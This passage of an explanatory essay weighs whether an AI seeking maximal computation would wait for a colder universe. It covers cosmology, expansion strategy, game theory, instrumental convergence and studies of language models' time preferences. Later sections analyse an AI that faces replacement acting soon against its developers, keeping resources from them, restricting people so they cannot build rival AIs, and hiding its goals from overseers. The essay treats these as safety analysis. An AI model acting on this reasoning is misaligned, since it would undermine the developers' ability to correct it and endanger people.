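This kind of waiting would soon stop being useful. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the advice about when not to start a computation, but warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. Today's chips use, by a rough estimate, 150,000 times the minimum energy. Improving their efficiency by 40% a year would bring them to that minimum, the Landauer limit, in about 35 years. The cooling of the cosmic background would take about 240 billion years to provide the same gain.

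Chips also improve only because people work on them, whereas the universe cools regardless. If everyone waited for better computers, nobody would build them. An AI that could speed up chip design might do better to use some of its energy on that than to save it all. Most computers today also run on electricity that their owners would not otherwise store, so leaving them idle for five years would save very little energy for later.

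## Rivals, losses and the reason to take resources early

An agent that plans to use its resources in a trillion years still has to collect them early, before rivals take them or the expansion of space puts them out of reach. It then has to keep them until it is ready to use them.

### Galaxies that move out of reach

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates how much of the universe an agent starting from Earth could ever affect. A signal sent today at the speed of light could reach any galaxy now within 16.5 billion light-years. That region contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure image, are already beyond that region.

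The region loses about one part in five billion of its volume each year, or roughly three galaxies. The table shows Ord's estimates of how much would remain after longer delays.

| Delay before setting out | Share of galaxies still within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | Only the 55 or so in our own Local Group |

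Ord concludes that there is little need to rush. Waiting a year is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by even one part in five billion, and a delay of a million years would lose very little.

Over billions of years, though, the losses outpace the gain from cooling. Each time distances in the universe double, a joule can erase twice as many bits. But the radius of the reachable region, adjusted for the expansion of space, falls by about half, so the region contains only about an eighth as many galaxies. An agent that delayed both expanding and computing would therefore lose about three-quarters of its potential computation with each doubling, until only its own group of galaxies was left.

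The value of distant galaxies depends on whether the agent needs results back from them. If it wants many separate computations, each galaxy can work alone at any time. If it wants a single answer, the other galaxies must send their results before the expansion isolates them, when the background radiation will have cooled only to about a six-thousandth of its present temperature. Ord estimates that a single galaxy computing 500 billion years from now could do about as much as a billion galaxies that had to report back in time.

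An agent could also bring distant matter home before the galaxies separate. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that it might collect about 2,700 times the mass of its own supercluster, but would use up more than 90% of the reachable matter doing so. This assumes it can travel at almost the speed of light and use dark matter and thin gas as fuel. Without those fuels, it would collect about a hundred times less.

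### How little it costs to start expanding

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue that an agent with one solar system could send probes to every galaxy within reach. Machines would first take Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors. Each new collector would power more mining, so the work would speed up and finish in about 31 years. The collectors would then power launchers that fired self-copying probes directly at other galaxies. On arrival, each probe would build its own collectors and send copies to the stars around it.

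The table shows what launching the probes would require if each delivers a 30-gram machine. The figures are based on the assumption that a third of the Sun's output becomes usable power and half of that power goes into the probes' motion.

| Rocket for slowing down | Speed, compared with light | Galaxies within range | Mass of each probe | Time needed to power all the launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
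| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 35 tonnes | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 15 tonnes | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 5 kg | 2.3 hours |

Six hours of sunlight is equivalent to less than a ten-billionth of the Earth's mass, so it would make little difference to an agent saving matter for the far future.

The 30-gram machine is the most speculative part of the plan. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that an acorn of about a gram can build an oak tree that makes more acorns, but nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock. With a 500-tonne machine based on an older, more cautious design, powering the launches would take up to 11,400 years, which is still short compared with a trillion years. Dust is also a risk, because at these speeds a speck can destroy a probe. If space contained ten times as much coarse dust as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, even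 leaving the Local Group would be difficult.

### What leaks away during the wait

Stars keep shining after the agent takes control of their galaxies. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a star like the Sun radiates away 0.07% of its mass. This loss is small only if the agent can use the remaining mass.

An agent that can only collect starlight loses any light it doesn't catch. A star like the Sun will have burned out by the time the cosmic background has halved in temperature, so this agent should use or store the light as it arrives. An agent that could take the star apart and fuse all of its hydrogen would get about 0.5% of the star's mass as energy, and letting the star shine would waste about a seventh of that energy. The lost starlight is negligible only for an agent that can turn most kinds of matter into energy.

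That ability may not require exotic technology. Ord notes that matter spiraling into a black hole releases 5.7% of its mass as light, about 80 times what the Sun gets from fusion. An agent that could feed its stars to black holes and capture the light would lose only about 1% of the energy it could collect by letting the stars shine first.

Galaxies also lose gas when exploding stars and active black holes blow it outwards. Sandberg and colleagues expect a large galaxy's gravity to hold back all but a few percent of this gas. They consider enclosing the whole Milky Way in a graphene balloon to catch the rest. The balloon would weigh as much as 1.8 million Suns and save only about ten times its own mass. Making it would mean mining hundreds of millions of solar masses of stars or gas for carbon. They decide the balloon probably isn't worth building.

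Collisions between galaxies also throw out stars and gas, but preventing one would take at least 3.5% of a galaxy's mass as fuel. Most of a galaxy's mass is dark matter, so if the agent could burn only ordinary matter, it would have to burn nearly all of that matter to avoid the collision.

These losses are tiny compared with a gain of 10^30. But in an online discussion of the paper by Sandberg and colleagues, one commenter objected that they are still astronomical in absolute terms, so an agent that wanted as much as possible would try to prevent them. The commenter also thought it contradictory that an agent that can ignore the light of every star would mind a newcomer using some of it. The agent might not mind a newcomer that used only the light, but one that copied itself and began converting the stars would cause much larger losses.

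### Can a waiting agent keep its territory?

Sandberg and colleagues assume that the waiting civilization acts as a single decision-maker and can hold its borders. They give two reasons to expect internal coordination. Civilizations that can't coordinate may destroy themselves with their own technology, so those that survive would mostly be coordinated. Decisions made before the probes leave could also last, especially if the probes are built to enforce them.

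Ord is less sure about the second point. Independent outposts make a civilization harder to destroy, but their values may drift so far that something very different replaces it. While the galaxies can still reach one another, a war or an ideology that starts in one could also spread to the rest. After about 150 billion years that danger disappears, because nothing can cross between groups of galaxies.

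Borders might be secure because a defender can stockpile far more equipment at home than an attacker can ship across interstellar space. But this also helps a young civilization that arises inside the sleeper's territory, since it too would be fighting at home. The sleeper can call for help, and as the call spreads outwards, the forces it can summon grow with the square of the time. Sandberg and colleagues say that which side wins depends on how many resources it takes to move those forces.

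The guards that a waiting agent leaves behind therefore have good reason to act before a newcomer grows strong. They might, for example, stop anyone from launching self-copying probes. Curtis and colleagues describe a harsher strategy they call "Spread and Suppress", in which an early arrival takes the black hole at the center of a galaxy and stops anyone else from gaining a foothold there.

Two mature civilizations that meet at a border would probably be about equally strong. Either could deter an invasion by threatening to destroy its own stored resources, so that the invader would use up resources and gain nothing. The threat wouldn't deter an attacker that wanted those stored resources destroyed. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a civilization that cares only about reducing suffering and meets one that plans to create a great deal of it.

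### Hanson's case that the impatient win

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a spreading population would stay coordinated enough to wait. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) assumes that colonists have varied goals, make their own decisions and cannot enforce a claim to a star that nobody has reached, so whoever arrives first gets it.

In the model, colonists settle at a star, build up resources and then launch N seeds, small craft that can found new colonies. On average, one seed in A survives the trip. If N is larger than A, the colonists at the frontier are multiplying, so some can leave slightly earlier with fewer seeds and still have successors. They get ahead of the others, and their descendants form the new frontier. This continues until N equals A and each colony has, on average, one surviving successor. The colonists at the frontier are then those who put the resources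 they gather into fast, tough seeds. *The Great Filter* makes the general point that colonists who travel too slowly or linger too long become outnumbered.

However, the colonists in the model take only what helps them leave quickly, and Hanson expects vast resources to remain unused. A patient agent that arrived later might still find plenty to save.

Armstrong and Sandberg reply that Hanson's process needs many short jumps. If probes fly directly from home to distant galaxies, at most two generations separate the first launch from the last colony, which leaves little room for selection. But Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, finds that probes launched at half the speed of light can get 86% farther if they stop every billion years to regain speed. *Relativistic Colonization*, a post on the same question, also finds expansion in stages more efficient and more plausible than direct flight.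 If probes travel in stages, there would be more generations and so more of the selection Hanson describes.

A patient agent could also expand as fast as an impatient one. Selection at the frontier works against agents that are slow to leave, but an agent that saves most of its matter for later can still leave promptly, because launching a few probes uses so little of it. It falls behind only if keeping up requires a large share of the matter it wants to save.

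Coordination could prevent such a race from starting. Hanson (2008) argues that how our descendants behave will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. In a mailing-list post, Hanson (2003) made the stronger claim that without unified control over the universe, nobody can override evolution in the long run. On this view, waiting depends almost entirely on having a single decision-maker.

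### Expanding without using much

Hanson and co-authors later developed the grabby aliens model, which separates quiet civilizations from "grabby" ones that expand and visibly change the space they occupy. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, explains that in this model, selection effects may explain why we live before any grabby civilization has reached us. If the model is right, others will probably take the galaxies around an agent that stays at home. This is a reason to expand early, but a grabby civilization could still save most of its matter for later.

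Ivliev argues that an advanced civilization could do most of its computing in one efficient place while sending out probes that take little energy to launch. A 10-kilogram probe traveling at 1% of the speed of light has about 4.5 × 10^13 joules of kinetic energy, roughly what sunlight delivers to a square kilometer near the Earth in nine hours. At one launch a year, sending a probe to each of the 10,000 or so star systems within 100 light-years would take 10,000 years. Such an expansion would be hard to see from a distance, so the lack of visible alien empires is only weak evidence against it.

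Under Ivliev's test, a civilization should send probes if pV > c, where p is the chance per billion years of a disaster that destroys a civilization confined to one place, V is the value of surviving it and c is the cost of the probes. Since c is tiny, almost any risk justifies sending them. But the test treats every probe as a working backup and leaves out the chance that one becomes a rival. Ivliev recognizes this danger elsewhere in the paper and expects careful civilizations to limit and audit their probes' copying. At 100 light-years, though, a question and its answer take 200 years, so a faulty probe could go unsupervised for a long time.

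### A game between two waiting agents

When nobody owns a resource, taking it is usually the best move whatever a rival does, because it takes so few resources to do so. Armstrong and Sandberg make the same argument about whole galaxies. Even civilizations that would be content to leave the universe empty have reason to claim it first, in case someone else uses it against them.

Resources that another agent already holds are different because the owner can fight back. Suppose agents A and B each have a store worth 1, and each must decide once whether to attack the other or leave it alone. The table uses invented numbers to show what A ends up with in three kinds of situation.

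| What happens | Weak defenses | Owner destroys its store if attacked | Strong defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A attacks, B waits | 1.7 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A waits, B attacks | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Both attack | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If defenses are weak, A does better by attacking, no matter what B does. The same is true for B, so they fight and each ends up with half of what it could have kept.

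If each agent would destroy its own store to keep it from an attacker, attacking a peaceful neighbor no longer benefits the attacker. Both agents can then wait, but only if they trust each other, because an agent that expects an attack does better by attacking too. With these numbers, A should wait only if it thinks the chance of B attacking is below 11%. With strong defenses, waiting is best in every case.

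Waiting is stable when an attack uses up more resources than it captures. It is also safe among agents that don't trust each other if an agent still waiting when a fight starts does at least as well as one that joins in.

The huge gain from waiting for a colder universe gives an agent no extra reason to leave its neighbor alone. Whoever ends up with the stores can save them for the far future, so cooling multiplies every number in the table by the same factor.

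A real wait would also give each agent billions of years to reconsider. Under the break-even rule, the yearly chance of losing everything must stay below one in 20 billion. Agents in separate galaxy clusters can accept a higher yearly risk, because they can't attack each other once the expansion of the universe has isolated them. If all the danger falls within the first 150 billion years, the full wait would still break even at a yearly risk of about one in two billion. Two agents in the same galaxy would remain within reach of each other throughout the wait.

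Waiting can also be unstable when the rivals' relative strength changes. In *Space races*, Sandberg considers two groups with the same technology racing to claim galaxies. If each can see what the other is doing, the richer group can send slightly faster probes to the same targets and win them all. While technology is still improving, both groups gain by delaying, because over a billion light-years a speed increase of about one part in a billion makes up for a year's wait. But if both wait until their technology is mature, the richer group wins. The poorer group may therefore do better to launch early and in secret.

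### Rivals, copies and successors on Earth

AI systems today are in a much less secure position than any of these agents. They run on chips and electricity that belong to companies, which can switch them off. Even an AI that somehow gained its own resources would have to keep them from its developer, governments and other AIs.

Several developers in the United States and China are building competing systems. An AI that held back could not assume that the others would too, since even developers can't reliably tell what goals their systems have. At best, this situation resembles the middle column of the table, where waiting requires trust. Each new release can also change which system is strongest, so a promise to wait that made sense one year might not the next.

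Many copies of one model may cooperate more easily, because they start with the same training and perhaps the same goals. But they receive different instructions and information, and a single copy can break an agreement. Suppose a million copies share control of a store, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance each year of deciding to spend it. The chance that at least one does so is then about one in a thousand a year, which is 20 million times the break-even rate. As with the guards of a sleeping agent, requiring many copies to agree would reduce this risk but not remove it.

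AI models also have short service lives. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and removed it from ChatGPT about two years later. An AI that expects to last two years on average faces a hazard rate of about 50% a year, ten billion times the highest rate at which waiting for a colder universe would make sense. Even saving energy for better chips would not benefit it if chip efficiency improves by 40% a year, because the risk of removal outweighs that gain.

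Replacement is a loss to the AI only if its successor has different goals, because a successor with the same goals can carry on the plan. But developers often retrain models to change how they behave, so an AI could not count on its successor sharing its goals.

An AI that expects a successor with different goals is like the poorer group in Sandberg's race. Its position will get worse, so if it acts at all, it has reason to act soon, even with poor odds. An AI that expects more capable successors with its own goals has reason to leave the attempt to them. The temperature of the universe does not affect the timing in either case. It would matter only after an AI had secured its resources against rivals, its own copies and the people able to replace it.

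## Whether AI systems would want as much computation as possible

The case for waiting applies to an agent that wants as much computation as possible and does not care when the computation happens. An AI might come to want this without anyone intending it, because computation is useful for many goals. But only some goals make it worth saving resources for a colder universe.

### The argument that most goals need resources

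The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. It would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it could then play no more chess. It would also have a reason to take more space, time, matter and free energy, regardless of who owned them, because they would help it play. Omohundro thought the same was true of almost all goals. *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that such systems will try not to waste any energy, and that efficiency improvements are worth more the sooner a system makes them. Cosmic cooling is an unusual efficiency improvement because an agent can get it only by waiting.

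Some things are useful for so many ultimate goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this idea *instrumental convergence*.

Sandberg and colleagues use this idea to explain why advanced civilizations would want to compute. An agent that values happiness could use more resources to create more happy minds, and one that values knowledge could discover and store more of it. Even an agent that values actions for their own sake has to change something in the world, which Sandberg and colleagues treat as a kind of information processing. An agent unsure of its values also has a reason to gather resources, so that it can serve several possible values at once.

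They conclude that the amount of information an agent can process and store is a good measure of how much value it can create. This claim is stronger than Omohundro's, because a chess robot could benefit from more energy without its success growing in proportion to the number of bits it can erase.

### Useful does not mean wanted

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates two claims that Bostrom's definition combines: that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of agents will pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

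Thorstad criticizes the argument that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity. That argument works only if agents want power to an extreme degree, and most people who want some money or influence have no wish to rule the world. The case for waiting has the same weakness, because an agent would wait only if it put total computation ahead of nearly everything else it could do with its resources for a trillion years.

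To show that current systems weigh several aims at once, Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The model could recognize the problem, but its answer is weak evidence about how an agent controlling large resources would behave, because a system with worse goals could give the same answer.

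Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents will seek power. In the best-known attempt, from 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues consider an agent that moves between states and gets a reward in each. They shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way and count how often each first move is best. Moves that keep more futures open are best at least as often as moves that keep fewer. Since shutdown leaves only one future, avoiding it is best under most arrangements of the rewards. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

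Thorstad replies by asking us to suppose that designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same method of counting, the agent would do best by entering Dreamland under most arrangements of the rewards. Few people would expect a real AI to do this. We can learn little about any particular agent from this count, because an agent acts on the goals it has, not on shuffled versions of them.

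The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also doubts that power is a convergent goal, but finds that agents may tend to keep their options open. This tendency would support saving resources more directly than it would support taking them, because energy can serve any purpose until it is spent.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea. He measures power by the range of outcomes, and of gambles over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. An agent with randomly chosen goals will tend to prefer one position to another if it offers everything the other does and more. He adds that this only tenuously supports the claim about resources, because it assumes that resources help with every goal.

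Tarsney also proves that some options cannot be ranked by power unless we know something about the agent's goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice and makes the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of one outcome of its choice to 25%, with the rest equally likely. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome should take the first option, but an agent that wants only to bring one about should take the second, because the first would give it a chance of only 11%.

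An agent that waits a trillion years similarly risks losing everything for a chance at an enormous gain. An easily satisfied agent would rather avoid the loss, while one that considers anything less than an astronomical amount of computation almost worthless would take the risk. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. The agent that Sandberg and colleagues describe already has such power over its region, but this does not determine when it will spend its resources.

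*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that these arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. That account also affects whether an agent would wait. If promoting a goal means making success more likely, an agent that wants to create at least a million happy minds should do it now, because a long wait adds risk. If it means achieving as much as possible, the agent might wait.

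The agent would also have to keep its goal until the end. Omohundro expects AIs to protect their goals, because a chess robot that stopped caring about chess would play less of it. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, argues that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. If so, a rational agent could still abandon its plan during the wait.

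*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about what present systems prefer. In the study, 23 language models chose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The larger models' choices were more consistent, and the largest contradicted themselves in fewer than 1% of the three-way comparisons sampled.

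The models moderately preferred outcomes that gave AIs power without coercion, and this preference was no stronger in larger models. Larger models generally disliked coercive power more. They were also less willing to have their preferences reversed in the future, which fits Omohundro's prediction that AIs would protect their goals. Mazeika and colleagues caution that this does not show that present models resist such changes. None of these results suggests that the models want unlimited resources.

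### Which goals would make an agent wait

Even an agent that wants more resources may have no use for them in a trillion years. The table gives an example of each of five kinds of goal.

| Kind of goal | Example | Would the agent wait for a colder universe? |
|---|---|---|
| Grows with total computation | Win as many games of chess as possible | Yes, if it is patient and safe enough |
| Bounded | Find the perfect way to play chess | No |
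| Diminishing returns | Create happy minds, with each tenfold increase adding the same value | It would save part of its resources and use the rest now |
| Concerns a particular place | Keep one coral reef healthy | No |
| Has a deadline | Design a vaccine before next winter | No |

The two chess goals lead to very different plans. Chess has roughly 5 × 10^44 legal positions. If an agent needed a thousand erasures for each of them, solving the game at today's background temperature would take at least 10^25 joules, which the Sun gives off in about a thirtieth of a second. An agent with even a little of the Sun's energy to spare would gain nothing by waiting.

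A common reply is that an agent with a bounded goal can still take unlimited resources, because it can always check its answer again. If each check halved the chance of a remaining mistake, a hundred checks would cut that chance to less than one in 10^30 and use only a few seconds' worth of sunlight. The agent might keep taking resources to check again or protect its answer, but it would have little reason to leave them unused until the universe was colder.

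Diminishing returns make an agent more cautious. Mazeika and colleagues found that a logarithmic curve often fits how language models value different quantities of the same thing. On this curve, going from ten happy minds to a hundred adds as much value as going from a hundred to a thousand.

Suppose an agent values computation in this way and could do 10^30 times as much by waiting. Let p be the chance that its store survives, and s the share of its resources that it saves. If the store is lost, the agent has only the computing it did early with the share 1 − s. If the store survives, nearly all its computing comes from the share s. Leaving out terms that don't depend on s, its expected value is

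(1 − p) ln(1 − s) + p ln s,

which is highest when s = p. The agent should therefore save a share of its resources equal to the chance that they will survive. This is an original calculation, and it holds as long as the gain from waiting is very large.

At the earlier hazard of one in 100 billion a year, the store has about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the full wait. An agent that maximized expected computation would still save everything, but the agent with logarithmic values would save only a millionth of its resources and use the rest now.

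Goals about particular places have natural time limits. In roughly a billion years, the brightening Sun will make the Earth too hot for a coral reef, and by then the background radiation will have cooled by less than a tenth. The agent might want energy from far beyond the Earth to protect the reef, but would have to use it while the reef still existed. Deadlines have the same effect. The vaccine designer might wait a few weeks for a better chip, but computing after the winter would be worthless to it.

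### What the discount factor in training does

Reinforcement learning trains a system by strengthening behavior that leads to reward. The developer can set a *discount factor*, γ, to determine how much later rewards count. If a system gets reward r₀ now, r₁ one step later and so on, training tries to increase

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

When γ is below 1, the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), a rough measure of how many steps ahead rewards still matter in training. If γ is 0.99, this horizon is 100 steps. A reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away counts about 0.004% as much.

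The length of a step depends on the task. For a system that acts ten times a second in a video game, 100 steps last ten seconds. By the earlier break-even rule, the discount factor γ would have to be above 0.99999999995 to reward waiting for a colder universe, even if each step lasted a year.

Developers can also set γ to 1, as they often do when they train language models, so that all rewards within an episode count equally. But the episode still ends, for example when the model has answered a question or finished a piece of software, and nothing that happens afterwards affects the reward. Training without a discount therefore doesn't teach a system to care about the distant future.

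The training process uses the discount factor to determine which behavior to strengthen, but the trained system need not have a preference that matches it. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and, where there were many keys, collected them and ignored the chests. Training had rewarded keys only as a means of opening chests, but the agent came to pursue them for their own sake. A system could similarly learn to want more computation because computation was useful in training, and keep wanting it beyond any horizon the developers had set.

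Another of Thorstad's examples shows the opposite mistake. An agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, and cut them down as fast as it could. In new places, this led to deforestation. The agent had learned to use resources quickly, which hurt it when it should have saved them.

Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer as systems train in a wider range of situations. That may be true for chests and trees, but no training task lets a system experience the results of a trillion-year delay. Its choice would depend on how it generalizes from what it has learned, including anything it has read about the far future. Mazeika and colleagues also warn against treating the reward model used in training as the language model's own values.

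### What language models choose

Researchers have begun to measure how patient language models are, usually by offering them a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. Many of these tests examine whether a model discounts exponentially or hyperbolically, the two patterns described earlier.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) includes a classic question of this kind, which asks a model to choose between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. Many people would wait the extra day for $110, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting can explain that reversal, but exponential discounting can't, because it treats every one-day delay alike.

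Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 immediately and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later amount at which the model was equally likely to choose either option. If a model were indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,000 in a year, for example, a dollar in a year would be worth 50 cents to it now.

GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve, and an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Among the models tested, the hyperbolic curve fitted larger ones better. Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean that these models give considerable weight to the distant future. The result describes only models whose answers produced a consistent curve, because the main analysis excluded the others.

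In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026), models answered a 27-item questionnaire that psychologists use with people. The answers are used to estimate k, which sets how steeply a reward's value falls with delay on a hyperbolic curve. Claude and Gemini models had a k of about 0.0016 a day, compared with 0.013 for human controls. At those rates, a reward loses half its value after about 625 days for the models and 77 days for the people.

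The models were therefore about eight times as patient as the people by this measure, but their patience was not stable. When the researchers had models reason step by step, a model with 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) became more impatient, while one with 8 billion became unexpectedly patient.

A second test checked whether models could take a deadline into account. They chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model that the study focused on, still chose the larger sum about half the time, largely because of the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. Current AI systems can therefore have a stable preference about time but fail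 to apply it to a simple plan.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, varied both the delay and the extra payment for waiting. They found that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model needed a smaller extra payment to wait when the delay was longer, which is the reverse of discounting. An 8-billion-parameter version behaved more normally, but it hardly discounted short delays.

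A model's patience can also depend on a single line of instructions. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models by telling them to be either future-oriented or present-oriented, then offering them choices involving a few cents and a few weeks. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini changed their answers almost as much as the test allowed. The other ten changed much less, and some, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to focus on the future. Grok-3 gave identical answers across all trials, while GPT-4o's answers to the same question varied.

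DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini also gave more patient answers when the researchers told them to act as a finance minister, and less patient ones when told to imagine living through a disaster. Their answers may therefore reflect the assigned role more than any lasting preference.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed a model's patience without changing its instructions. They added a pattern of numbers to the internal activity of Qwen3-4B, which raised the relative odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4. Adding the pattern more strongly made the model's writing worse. If this method works in more capable systems, developers may be able to adjust an AI's patience after training it.

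A choice that looks impatient may also result from limited planning, in which a model fails to consider later consequences at all. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates limited planning separately from discounting, and also allows for a tendency to repeat earlier actions and for occasional random choices. Better planning could make future systems act more patiently even if they cared no more about the future than current ones do.

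### From six months to a trillion years

Over cosmic time, the shape of a model's discount curve greatly affects how much it values a delayed dollar. The table shows the value today of one dollar received after various delays, under two curves. The first is hyperbolic and uses the figure of 0.0016 a day for Claude and Gemini. The second is exponential and matches the first at 186 days, the longest delay in the questionnaire. These are original calculations, not results from the studies.

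| Delay | Hyperbolic value | Exponential value |
|---|---|---|
| 93 days | 87 cents | 88 cents |
| 186 days | 77 cents | 77 cents |
| 5 years | 26 cents | 8 cents |
| 100 years | 1.7 cents | Less than 10^-22 dollars |
| 1.4 trillion years | About 10^-12 dollars | A decimal with about 311 billion zeros after the point |

Under the hyperbolic discount curve, the full wait reduces the value of a unit of computation by a factor of only about 10^12. If waiting made 10^30 times as much computation possible, waiting would still be worth about 10^18 times as much as computing now. Under the exponential curve, the extra computation would make no practical difference.

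This calculation does not predict that Claude or Gemini would wait. The two curves differ by at most about a cent on the dollar within the questionnaire's range, so we can't tell from the answers which one the models follow. Mazeika and colleagues used delays of up to five years, which is long enough to distinguish the curves. But the full wait is 280 billion times longer than that, and a curve that fits five years of choices could have almost any shape afterward.

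The questions are also about money, not computation. People can invest money, so a preference for an earlier payment may reflect the interest they could earn. A language model answering a questionnaire usually receives nothing and may only be repeating what people tend to say, so its answer doesn't show what it would do with energy it controlled.

Even a model that really discounted hyperbolically would not keep to the plan unless it could bind itself, for the reason given earlier. Developers also usually replace their models within a few years, so nobody has observed whether one model's preferences stay stable over even a decade.

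## What the argument means for when people deploy advanced AI

The argument is about when an AI would use its energy, but people have to decide on deployment long before that. It might lead people to hope that an AI that wanted as much computation as possible, and saved its energy for a trillion years, would leave them alone in the meantime. They might even hope for a bargain in which people use resources now and the AI uses them later. And if most of what matters lies in the far future, delaying advanced AI by a few decades might seem to lose almost nothing.

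### Would a waiting AI leave people alone?

An AI that followed the aestivation plan would be busiest at the start, because it would have to take control of matter before it could go dormant. People would face this active period first, so the later dormancy would not give them time to prepare.

People might not be safe while the AI sleeps, either. Sandberg and colleagues consider what a sleeping civilization could do about younger ones inside its territory. It could limit their technology or eventually bring them into its own system. They note that the simplest solution is to stop younger civilizations from emerging at all. They were writing about aliens, but the guards of a sleeping AI would face a similar choice about people.

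The AI would have more reason to worry about a rival AI that people might build than about the resources they use. The Earth contains only about 3 × 10^-18 of the Milky Way's mass, so an AI that controlled the galaxy would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth alone. But people who had built one powerful AI could build another, which might take the first one's stored resources. If the chance of that were one in a billion, the first AI's expected loss would be about 300 million times the value of the Earth's matter. An AI that cared only about total computation would therefore have a strong reason to restrict people.

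If an AI did nothing, people would learn little about its goals. It might be waiting for a colder universe, it might have already achieved a modest goal, or it might still be too weak to get what it wants. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström points out that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with what people want, may understand its situation well enough to hide its goals or its intelligence.

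Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that their AI has dangerous long-term goals. They expect a harmless AI to get through a year without incident 99% of the time, and a dangerous but patient one 95% of the time. After a quiet year, they should lower their estimate only to about 19%. A quiet year is strong evidence only against goals that would have made the AI act within that year.

### Could people have the present and an AI the far future?

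A bargain over time between people and a patient AI looks attractive because they want resources at different times. Someone who expects to live for a century has no personal use for energy in a trillion years, and the AI loses very little if people use some energy first. At today's rate, people would use the energy in about 7 × 10^12 kilograms of matter in a billion years, or one part in 3 × 10^17 of the Sun's mass.

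People could have far more than that. If they caught all of the Sun's light, they would have almost 20 trillion times as much power as they use now. The AI could still use nearly all of the Sun's mass later, if it could turn that mass into energy.

These gains depend on the disputed physics. If Bennett and colleagues are right, an AI has no reason to leave starlight unused, so it would want the same light people do. They would then have to divide a limited supply, and the AI's patience would do much less to help them agree.

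People's demand for energy could also grow. If it rose by 1% a year, it would reach the Sun's whole output in about 3,000 years. People would then want the matter the AI was saving, unless the bargain limited growth.

Neither side could easily hold the other to such a bargain. The AI would get its share last, so it would have to trust people and their descendants for a trillion years. By the break-even rule, the yearly chance that they broke the agreement would have to be below about one in 20 billion. The AI could avoid this risk by taking control of the physical matter now and letting people use some of it. But people would then depend on the AI's goodwill, because they could not punish it for changing the terms.

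Dividing resources by place would be easier to enforce in the long run. If people kept the Milky Way and its neighbors and the AI took more distant galaxies, the expansion of space would stop either side from reaching the other after about 150 billion years. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that civilizations worried about invasion would value these "exponentially growing moats". Until the two sides were out of reach, each would have to defend its borders or trust the other.

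Sandberg and colleagues also suggest why a powerful agent might share without being forced to. A civilization that is unsure of its own values might make room for the goals of aliens it meets, especially if those goals are easy to accommodate. Two civilizations with compatible goals might join together. An AI with real doubts about its values might treat people the same way, but an AI that was certain that only computation mattered would not. Sandberg and colleagues make these points briefly, about aliens, and do not develop them into a plan for dividing resources between people and AI.

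People would need to settle any bargain before they deployed the AI, while they could still refuse. They would also need to check that the AI wanted what it appeared to want, which developers cannot yet do reliably. The possible gains from a bargain are therefore a reason to get better at checking an AI's goals before deploying it.

### Why a huge future makes delay look cheap

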